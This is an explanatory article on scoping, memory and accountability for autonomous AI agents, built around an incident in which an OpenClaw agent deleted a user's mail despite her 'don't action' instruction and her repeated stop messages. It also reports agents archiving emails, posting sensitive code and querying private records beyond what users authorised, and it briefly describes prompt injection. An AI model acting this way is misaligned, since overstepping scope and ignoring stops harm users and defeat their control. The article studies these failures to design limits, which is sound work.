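# Setting limits on autonomous AI agents: scope, memory and accountability

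## What people hand over to an AI agent and why it needs limits

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. A chatbot without tools can only answer with text. The same model can send and delete mail if it has access to a mailbox, and can run any command its user could run if it has access to a computer's command line.

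People now hand over many everyday personal and work tasks to AI agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly among programmers in early 2026, can run on a user's own computer and take orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Its website advertises that it can clear the user's inbox, send emails, manage a calendar and check in for flights, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). Some users also give agents access to money. *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* (Landymore) reports that an OpenAI researcher gave an OpenClaw agent its own social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. By his own account, he lost $450,000 when the agent gave the wallet's contents to a stranger who had begged for them.

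AI agents are attractive because the user doesn't have to do the work or watch it being done. But this means there may be nobody watching when a question comes up about what the agent may do, what it may remember or who is accountable for the result, so somebody has to decide these things beforehand.

### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The user types a request. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the request with background instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is text requesting one action from outside software, such as running a command or deleting a file. The tool call names a tool and fills in the details, and the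 harness, not the model, runs the tool. The harness then adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call.

In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to its programming agent, a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, without the user specifying any of them.

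Every action passes through the harness, so that is where software can refuse an action or pause to ask a person. The user's instructions in the chat, by contrast, are part of the prompt, and they steer the model only while the harness keeps them there.

The prompt cannot grow past the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out, and every result takes up room. When the history passes a certain length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the agent continues from there. Engineers call this compaction. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the process.

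The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The term comes from agency law, the body of law about people who act for others. The provider builds the agent or its model, and the deployer puts the agent to use in a product or an organisation. When a company buys a mail agent for its staff, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer, while the principal may be the company or the employee who types the request. A hobbyist who installs an agent at home is both deployer and principal.

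### The inbox incident of February 2026

One such user was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. For some weeks she had let OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini, sort a small "toy" inbox that held nothing important. This worked, and in February 2026 she let it sort her real inbox too.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts when Yue asked it to check this inbox too. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

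The agent started deleting messages instead. Yue's screenshots show its commands arriving in the chat between her own messages. One, with the comment "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept coming, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not halt the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

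Yue said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which dropped her instruction. This fits how the loop works, and researchers have since reconstructed the case in the laboratory. But when another user suggested that the agent might have had general instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, might have missed something, and had not yet figured this part out. Her replies appear in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

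OpenClaw's documentation page *Command queue* offers a likely explanation for why the stop messages failed. By default, a message that arrives while the agent is working reaches the model only after the running tools have finished. If one of those tools is a command that loops through a mailbox, it can delete a lot of mail before then. Under two other settings, the message waits until the entire run is over. Only an "interrupt" setting or an explicit stop command aborts the work. Tom's Hardware reported that readers later told Yue that OpenClaw recognises a plain "stop". Her messages all contained other words, so the harness may have queued them as ordinary conversation. However, the documentation dates from months after the February incident, and the settings may have been different then.

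In Claude Code, as in OpenClaw, a typed correction waits for running tool calls to finish. Pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels them at once. Someone used to talking to the agent will naturally try to stop it with a message, which is slower.

Reports of the damage vary. At Mobile World Congress in Barcelona the following month, the researcher Kate Crawford said the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. Landymore quotes the agent's reply when Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction. It began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" and put the number of trashed and archived emails in the hundreds. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because Yue's question had put the instruction back into the prompt. The model could have produced this confession whether or not the instruction was there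 during the deletions.

All three kinds of limit mattered in those few minutes. A task's scope is the actions, data, tools and time span that the principal has authorised, and any action outside it is overreach. Here, the scope covered reading the inbox and making suggestions, but not deletion.

Memory matters here because Yue had stated her limit only in the chat. OpenClaw also keeps a file of lasting notes, which effectively survive compaction. The agent added a sound rule to that file only after the incident, requiring itself to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing.

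Accountability is the least settled of the three. Yue blamed herself for what she called a "rookie mistake". Ahmed asked whether responsibility lay with the user, the developer or a lack of regulation, and reported Crawford's complaint about "accountability laundering", in which a company excuses itself by saying that the algorithm did it. Crawford wanted an end-to-end audit to establish what went wrong and who was responsible. The AI Incident Database lists Peter Steinberger as OpenClaw's developer and Yue as both its deployer and one of those harmed. Her case is easy because she chose the tool, wrote the instruction and lost the mail. If the messages had belonged to a client or an employer, an admission on social media would not have settled the matter.

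### Able to delete, but not authorised to

OpenClaw could delete Yue's mail because the connection that let it search the inbox also let it trash messages. Permission is what the software technically lets an agent do, and scope is what the principal has authorised it to do. Permission often exceeds scope because people tend to connect a whole account or computer and then ask for something much smaller. Claude Code, for example, can run any command its user could type, whatever the task.

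The distinction matters even when no harm results. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list of recommendations, but it has also already archived several threads and deleted a handful of promotional messages. In another scenario, a programmer lets an agent diagnose an error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but along the way it uses the programmer's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Both agents would pass a test that checked only for task completion, and Emily's would also pass one that checked only for harm.

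Zhang and colleagues argue that unauthorised action erodes Emily's control and trust even if she lost nothing and saved a minute, and that at work she may have to answer for what the agent did. She also has a more practical reason to object. She now knows that her instruction did not stop the agent, and the next message it deletes may be one she needed.

### Why plain-language instructions leave gaps

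Ordinary software has used access control for decades to limit what each user may do. In role-based access control, an administrator decides which operations each role may perform, and the software checks every request against that list. If a clerk may read invoices but not approve them, the software refuses every attempt to approve one, however reasonable the request.

An agent gets much of its authority from the user's instructions, which can be vague or incomplete. "Tidy up my inbox", for example, leaves open whether the agent may delete emails and whether an old newsletter counts as clutter. Many instructions also omit the step that turns out to matter. The programmer in the forum scenario had not mentioned posting, and people can hardly rule out each bad step in advance when they don't know which steps the agent will choose. The model fills these gaps with its own interpretation.

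In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) point to further difficulties. Agents are nondeterministic, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. They can also take an arbitrary range of actions, and they mix instructions with data. The user's request and the contents of the mailbox reach the model as text in the same prompt, so a command in an email may steer the agent as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

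Yue's instruction, "Don't action until I tell you to," was clear, so ambiguity does not explain her case. The problem was that the instruction was held in the model's context window, where incoming mail could push it out. An access list is stored outside that window, so no amount of mail can displace it.

Going back to access lists would bring its own problem, because the right rule depends on the person and the occasion. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that passport details may go only to recognised airlines. If a provider built that rule into its product for everyone, it would obstruct a customer who books through a specialist travel service and be too loose for one who never wants the details shared. Yue's wishes were even harder to put in a list, because she wanted the agent to delete mail, but only later and only what she had approved.

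### What each check costs

An agent can ask for approval before it acts, but reviewing every action can take the owner about as long as doing the task by hand. If the agent proposes to delete 400 messages and the owner spends five seconds on each, the review takes more than half an hour. Approving the whole list at once is much faster, but then the agent has in effect decided about every message the owner did not look at.

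Michael and Roesner, citing earlier research on software permissions, note that people who face too many prompts often grant more than they should. Granting permissions automatically spares people the prompts, but they then see less of what the agent does and have less control over it.

Commercial agents leave part of this choice to the user. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. Another mode allows edits without asking but still asks about most commands. In automatic mode, a second program reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky, so the user sees fewer questions and makes fewer of the decisions.

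Skipping a check matters more when no one can undo the action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit with a few keystrokes. It has no such copy for actions on remote systems, such as a change to an online database. For these actions, Anthropic leaves the user to rely on permission settings, which have to be right before the agent acts.

People also drop checks because things have gone well. Yue said the agent had gained her trust over those weeks with the toy inbox. But by her account, the size of the real inbox set off the compaction, and the trial on the small one had not tested for that.

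## How much autonomy people want and how much they grant

Yue gave OpenClaw more freedom after it had done well on a small inbox. Surveys and usage records show how much freedom other people are willing to give agents. The surveys cover many kinds of task, but most are about imagined agents. The usage records cover real agents, mostly ones that write software.

### What people say they want

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, ranging from booking travel to support during emotional distress. Each participant rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

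Most answers fell between the extremes. Participants chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of ratings and "none" in 16.0%. The averages varied by area:

| Area of life | Average desired automation (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
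| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The average answer for personal finance was near the middle, but people disagreed about it. It had the third-highest share of people answering "the entire amount" (17.0%) and the second-highest share answering "none" (18.7%). A banking agent with one fixed level of autonomy would suit neither group.

Wheeler and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each of several factors relates to willingness to delegate, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor, with each extra point on a five-point scale going with 0.47 points more delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for that task (0.16 points) or expected to save money (0.07 per point), and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling (0.08 per point). Wanting the AI to take the lead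 also went with more delegation (0.20 per point), but that is nearly the same thing as wanting to delegate. All of these are correlations, and good experiences of delegating may build trust as well as follow from it.

In this model, among people who trusted an agent equally and were considering the same area of life, those more concerned about privacy were about as willing to delegate as the rest. The estimate for privacy concern was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043, which is narrow enough to rule out a large direct link. People may still care what an agent sees or keeps, because the model holds trust and area of life constant. If someone distrusts an agent because it might leak their bank details, that concern is counted under trust. Privacy concern also differed by area of life and was highest in mental health and personal finance.

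Wheeler and colleagues divide the question of how much autonomy an AI should have into four: how much of the task the AI carries out (execution), how far the person stays involved (collaboration), how much the AI directs the work (leadership), and who has the final say over actions that matter (authority). One participant wanted to hand over most of the execution but keep the authority. The agent would find and coordinate appointment times, but it would have to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

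The researchers describe a general preference for "bounded autonomy", with the person often keeping final authority, but it is less clear how many people want this. People explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable written answers. They far more often asked the AI to help or work alongside them (66.2%) or to do the task itself (48.0%), and in about a quarter of answers they asked for both. People may not mention a right they take for granted, and the survey had no rating question about authority that could show whether this is so.

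### Objecting to an email that was good enough

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a smaller study, looked at authority with a real agent. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. They asked it to find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check that an assignment was ready to submit. After each task they rated the agent on five-point scales.

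The agent sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students raised this in their written comments. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and 2.40 for the assignment check, although the researchers had designed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes. Trust was 3.10 for the email and 3.80 for the assignment check. In the assignment check, the agent had only identified a file, so the student could still look at it before submitting anything.

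Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. The reaction also appeared in the scheduling task, where 8 of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they had not asked for, though they were generally happy with the schedule.

The email case is odd because the task was to draft *and send* the message, so sending was within scope. One student admitted having told the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Permission for a kind of action does not always amount to consent to the particular action that follows. The students had authorised an email that did not exist yet, and they could only judge its wording once the agent had written it.

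The evidence that authorisation mattered more than quality is suggestive but not conclusive. The email had the lowest rating for success, 3.70, while the other four tasks scored at least 4.30, so some of the unease may have come from the writing. The email was both irreversible and visible to another person, and the study cannot separate their effects. The participants were 20 students from one university department.

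### What workers want at work

Work came sixth of the nine areas in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, but jobs contain very different tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, collected from 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025. Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, even after the survey prompted them to think about job loss and enjoyment. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks, and several welcomed help with organising their work but not with creating it.

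The survey also used a five-level scale of human involvement, from an agent working alone (H1) to one that needs continuous human involvement (H5). Equal partnership, the middle level, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level than AI experts thought necessary.

Shao and colleagues read this as a preference for human agency. However, they asked workers how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A worker who picked a high level may have wanted to stay involved, or may have doubted that an AI could manage alone. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, which may have eased such doubts but is less likely to have weakened a wish to stay involved.

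### What people let agents do

The largest body of evidence on behaviour comes from Anthropic's records of Claude Code. The default at the time was manual mode, which prompted users for approval, but users could choose to have everything approved automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

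Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026.

Newer figures suggest that people have continued to loosen the controls, although they use a different measure from the February study and so can't establish a trend. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automated reviewer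 as the default for most individual and team plans, so a session without prompts since then may reflect the company's choice as much as the user's.

Researchers outside the company have found a similar shift. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several programming agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months. Developers who volunteer their logs are early adopters, so the share may be lower among other developers.

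### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic found that the same group both lets the agent do more and stops it more often. There are at least four explanations for this apparent contradiction.

The simplest explanation is that people come to trust the agent as they see it do well, and stop checking each step, as Yue did. Anthropic described the gradual rise in auto-approval as a steady accumulation of trust. But growing trust alone should lead to fewer interruptions, unless people also give the agent harder work over time, which Anthropic acknowledges is possible.

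Fatigue would also raise auto-approval, since people who are tired of prompts can switch them off. Anthropic put more weight on this explanation in August, when it was arguing for its automated reviewer. It pointed out that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many click through by reflex. The rise in interruptions counts against the most pessimistic version of this explanation, in which experienced users turn off the prompts and walk away, because users have to be watching to interrupt.

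In February, Anthropic favored the interpretation that people move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring it, letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, give this some support. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that these developers kept control in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result.

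But the rise from 5% to 9% is weak evidence of closer monitoring. A user who approves each action can object by refusing at the prompt. Without prompts, the user has to interrupt instead, so the count goes up even if the user is no more watchful. Longer turns have a similar effect because each one leaves more time to interrupt. People also interrupted for mostly mundane reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

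Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct agents. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7%. Most of the checking therefore came after the agent had stopped. Users can still reject code at that point, but a correction comes too late if the agent has already sent an email.

More checking does not always mean better checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had participants work with an agent on programming tasks that contained hidden defects. In 23 instances, they only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. Oversight improved in a second round, apparently because participants targeted their checks better and better understood the results. They did not check more often, so counting checks would not have revealed the improvement.

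The fourth explanation is selection. The experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic's figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from their first week, while more cautious people may have used the agent less or stopped using it.

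A later study shows how much the mix of users and tasks can matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and rates each user's expertise at the task on five levels. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, while each prompt from an expert led to about twelve, or 140% more. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up in expertise was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 41% over four steps. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the product, but a similar adjustment could shrink the gap in auto-approval too.

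Selection and the old default settings probably account for part of the pattern, since new users started with prompts switched on and had to find the setting to turn them off. The published data cannot show how much is left for the other three explanations. Several kinds of data would help:

- Records that follow the same people from their first session, including those who quit, would show whether individuals change or the cautious ones drop out.
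- Interruptions per minute of agent work, compared for tasks of similar difficulty, would remove the effect of longer turns.
- A harmless test action that looks dangerous, placed in sessions without prompts, would show whether anyone is watching closely enough to stop it. Monitoring predicts that experienced users would catch more of these than new users, and fatigue predicts that they would not.
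- The moment at which people switch to auto-approval would help to separate trust from fatigue. Trust should lead them to switch after a run of successful tasks, and fatigue after a run of prompts.

The change of default in August also created a natural experiment, because business customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan kept the old default for a while. Comparing them with the users whose default changed, before and after the change, would show how many people accept whatever setting they are given.

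### Do people do what they say?

The students wanted to approve an email before it went out, while many programmers switch approval off. This is partly because the actions differ. A programmer can usually test code and undo a bad change. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's general programming interface were irreversible.

Programmers also keep control of the larger decisions. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. They refuse just 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. In Wheeler and colleagues' terms, they hand over execution and keep much of the authority. Experienced users' stated preferences fit this pattern. Of the 21 surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in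 at key milestones, and another two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

How much people use AI doesn't reliably show how much they want automated. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with conversations on Anthropic's chatbot from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the usage. People may want a task automated but not use a tool for it because they have no access to one, don't know how it could help or work for an employer that forbids it. Usage can also overstate the demand for autonomy, since a programmer's habit of skipping prompts is a poor guide to how a mail agent should treat someone's correspondence.

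### The argument over full autonomy

Supporters of wide delegation argue that required approvals take up users' time and add little safety. In a test by Anthropic, paid testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while the company's automated reviewer stopped about nine in ten.

Anthropic argues that people grant agents less autonomy than the models can handle. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

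Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about approvals does not depend on its motives. Willison, an independent commentator, accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but notes that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The claim about unused capability is weaker. A higher success rate shows that agents finish more tasks, but an agent can finish a task and still exceed its scope, as the one that archived Emily's emails did.

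Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for a firm upper limit on autonomy. They rank AI systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses among paths, picks tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent, at the highest level, can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

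The researchers then examine how values such as accuracy, privacy, safety and security change along this scale. They concede that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but they find that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow with each step. At the lower levels, developers decide which functions exist and can block the dangerous ones. At the highest level, an agent that writes and runs new code can cause breaches that no developer foresaw, and might override the controls meant to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues see many foreseeable harms in that level of autonomy and no clear benefit.

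They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People checked the warning against other systems and found it was wrong. The example supports keeping a person in charge where one mistake could be catastrophic. It is less helpful for deciding whether an agent may do low-risk tasks unsupervised, such as renaming files overnight.

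The definition of a fully autonomous agent is the weak point of the paper's argument. In the paper's table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and executes new code. Claude Code and its competitors do that routinely, so on this reading the paper opposes a class of products that people already use. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" allows a narrower reading, under which a programming agent confined to one folder, with no network access and no power to change those limits, would fall outside the ban however much code it wrote. The narrower reading is easier to defend because it targets the loss of human control rather than the writing of code.

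Some people reject even the narrower version. Mitchell and colleagues cite the view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that people should still keep some control over any such system. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, which supports this reply. A developer can give a very capable model little freedom to act, so limiting autonomy need not limit how capable models become.

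Most advocates of wide delegation do not ask for full autonomy in the narrower sense either. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) responds directly to Mitchell and colleagues. It calls their concerns genuine but says that the agents it has in mind would work within a delegated scope, with verified credentials and a legal duty to serve their principals. The open question, according to the paper, is whether large platforms may shut out agents that users have authorised. Anthropic's automated reviewer is likewise designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination.

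The remaining disagreement is about what counts as human control when nobody is watching the agent. Supporters of wide delegation think that limits set in advance can be enough if someone can step in. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that fixed limits can keep up with an agent that keeps finding new ways to act. Their doubt is strongest where an agent can change its own limits or where a single error is irreversible. When neither is true, well-written limits that the software enforces matter more than having a person approve each step.

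## Writing down what an agent may do

Limits set in advance work only if they are well written. Most tasks start with a sentence typed into a chat, such as "suggest what to delete, but wait for me", which is roughly what Yue asked OpenClaw to do. The same request can also be written as a contract, a four-part boundary or a set of rules for tools, each of which catches only some mistakes.

### What a specification has to cover

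The words "wait for me" cover two stages. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as the authority a user delegates for a task, and an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Here the user grants the agent enough authority to look through the mail and may later approve some deletions.

A full specification settles seven points:

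| Element | Question | An answer for the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What result does the user want? | A list of messages worth deleting |
| Data | What may the agent read? | Messages in the work inbox |
| Tools | Which functions may it call? | Search and read |
| Permitted effects | What may change? | Nothing in the mailbox or outside it |
| Spending and time limits | How much may it use, and until when? | One pass through the inbox, today |
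| Conditions for asking | When must it stop and ask? | Before any deletion |
| Return of control | How does the task end? | The agent delivers the list and stops |

Tools and effects need separate entries because a tool's name doesn't reveal everything the tool does. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. They suggest giving each tool an "effect contract" that describes what it may read, send and change. Software could then compare the contract with the user's limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests a version for ordinary users, who write rules about what an agent may spend, send, delete or read.

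A spending limit has to cover the whole task. Suppose a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two other agents, each with a limit of one. Both can obey their limits and the user still ends up with two items. A single agent can cause the same problem by ordering again after a timeout if the first order had gone through.

People often fail to specify when the agent must return control because they assume that it will stop when it has finished. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) recommends explicit stop conditions, such as a deadline, a maximum number of attempts or a level of uncertainty at which the agent must give up. It describes missing stop conditions as a common source of runaway behaviour.

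### The request in plain language

Plain language takes seconds to write and can express almost any wish. In Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails*, a template for its browser agent, the user describes which messages to look for and which to leave alone. The agent then flags candidates for deletion and waits for approval.

"Suggest what to delete, but wait for me" covers the purpose and one condition for asking. It leaves out archiving, which Yue's original wording, as Willison quotes it, did mention, so the model has to decide whether archiving is allowed. The model also has to decide whether it may unsubscribe from a newsletter, which sends a message to an outsider, or look in other accounts for context. It even has to decide what counts as approval, because a reply of "looks good" might approve the whole list or just acknowledge it.

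### The request as a contract

Zhang and colleagues needed a way to judge whether an agent had overstepped, so they wrote each of their test tasks as an authorization contract, A = (I, C, O). I is the user's instruction, C is a set of completion criteria, and O is a set of out-of-authorization actions. A contract for the inbox might be:

- **I:** "Suggest what to delete, but wait for me."
- **C:** The agent gives the user a list of messages it recommends deleting.
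- **O:** The agent deletes a message that the user has not approved, or archives any message.

The evaluator reads the record of the whole run and makes two independent judgements. The agent has completed the task if it met at least one criterion in C, and it has acted outside its authorization if it took at least one action in O. An agent that delivers a good list and deletes three newsletters along the way has done both.

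O contains only mistakes that somebody has thought of, so an agent that unsubscribed the user from every mailing list would pass the inbox contract. Zhang and colleagues took their set of mistakes from documented cases of agents overstepping, and they acknowledge that their measure misses any other kind of overreach.

The contract is also only a way to score an agent's actions, and it does not block any of them. In the tests, the agent received the instruction but not the list of forbidden actions, and the researchers left those actions possible to see whether the agent would take them. A company could use such contracts to test an agent before giving it to staff, but it would still need a separate safeguard to prevent a deletion.

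### The request as a four-part boundary

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, describe what is permitted instead. Their boundary is B = (D, T, S, H), where D is the data the agent may access, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task and H how long it may continue. Their "scope" means only the objective of the task, not everything the user has authorised. For the inbox:

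- **D:** Messages in the work inbox.
- **T:** Searching and reading.
- **S:** Recommending messages for deletion.
- **H:** Until the agent has delivered the list.

A run is a sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ. For each action, φ(aᵢ, B) is 1 if the action breaks the boundary B and 0 if it does not. Cao and colleagues say authorization drift occurs when φ is 1 for at least one action and the agent broke the boundary in pursuit of the user's goal, not because an attacker told it to. In their example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and supplies the contact record it needs. The agent also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to make the draft richer.

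Because the boundary lists what is allowed, it also excludes actions that nobody foresaw. Unsubscribing from a newsletter is outside T and S even if the user never considered it. The four parts also show which kind of limit the agent broke. Reading another account is data drift, and calling a deletion tool is tool drift. Creating filters for future mail goes beyond the objective, and checking the inbox again tomorrow goes beyond the permitted time.

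The boundary has no completion criteria, so an agent that does nothing complies with it. It also can't include an instruction to wait for the user's approval. Once the user approves some deletions, somebody has to write a new boundary that adds the deletion tool, limits it to the approved messages and expires once those messages are deleted.

Someone must also judge whether an action fits the words in D and S. Cao and colleagues automated this judgment for their benchmark by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of violations prepared in advance. The definition covers unforeseen actions, but the list misses them, as does the contract.

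### The request as rules for tools

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, turn limits into rules that software can check without interpreting a sentence. Each rule has four parts:

- an effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid"
- the name of a tool
- conditions on the details of the tool call, such as the recipient of an email
- a fallback, which determines what happens if Progent blocks the call

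The fallback can end the run, ask the user what to do, or send the agent an error message so it can try another way. If an "allow" and a "forbid" rule both match, the "forbid" rule takes precedence. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

With simplified notation and invented tool names, the first stage of the inbox task needs two rules:

```
allow search_email when account = "work"
allow read_email   when account = "work"
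```

Neither rule mentions deletion, but Progent would still block deletion, archiving and unsubscribing because no rule allows them. It would do so even if compaction had dropped the user's instruction.

The user could add a rule that forbids deletion and has "ask the user" as its fallback. But an agent that tried to delete 400 messages would then trigger 400 questions, which is not what the user meant by waiting. It would be better to let the agent finish its list and then add a rule for the messages the user has picked:

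```
allow delete_email when id in ["m17", "m42"]
```

The user would have to remove any rule forbidding deletion first, because it would override this one.

Progent treats such a change as an expansion of the agent's authority. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing the old one did not. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but any other change is an expansion and needs approval. It compares the policies using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true together. The model could therefore propose a rule that lets it delete mail, but the rule would not take effect without approval. Users can remove this protection by setting Progent to approve every expansion automatically.

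Progent also supports policies that apply to every task. An employer could forbid deleting any message from its lawyers, and give that policy priority over any employee's request.

The three formal versions of the inbox request handle the same behaviour differently:

| What the agent does | Contract | Boundary | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a message without approval | Overreach | Overreach | Blocked |
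| Unsubscribes from a newsletter | Missed | Overreach | Blocked |
| Reads a letter from the user's doctor in the work inbox | Missed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Checks the inbox again the next day | Missed | Overreach | Allowed |
| Never produces a list | Incomplete | No violation | No effect |
| Deletes a message the user has approved | Allowed | Overreach until someone redraws the boundary | Blocked until someone adds a rule |

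The rules also depend on how finely the software divides its tools. OpenClaw worked through Yue's mail by running commands. A user who allows a general command tool so that the agent can search, without restricting the commands, also allows the agent to delete mail.

A limit can also disappear between a correct policy and the service that carries out the action. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy records both restrictions, but the system then issues the agent a credential that contains only a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver anything to anyone. They express the requirement as:

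α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

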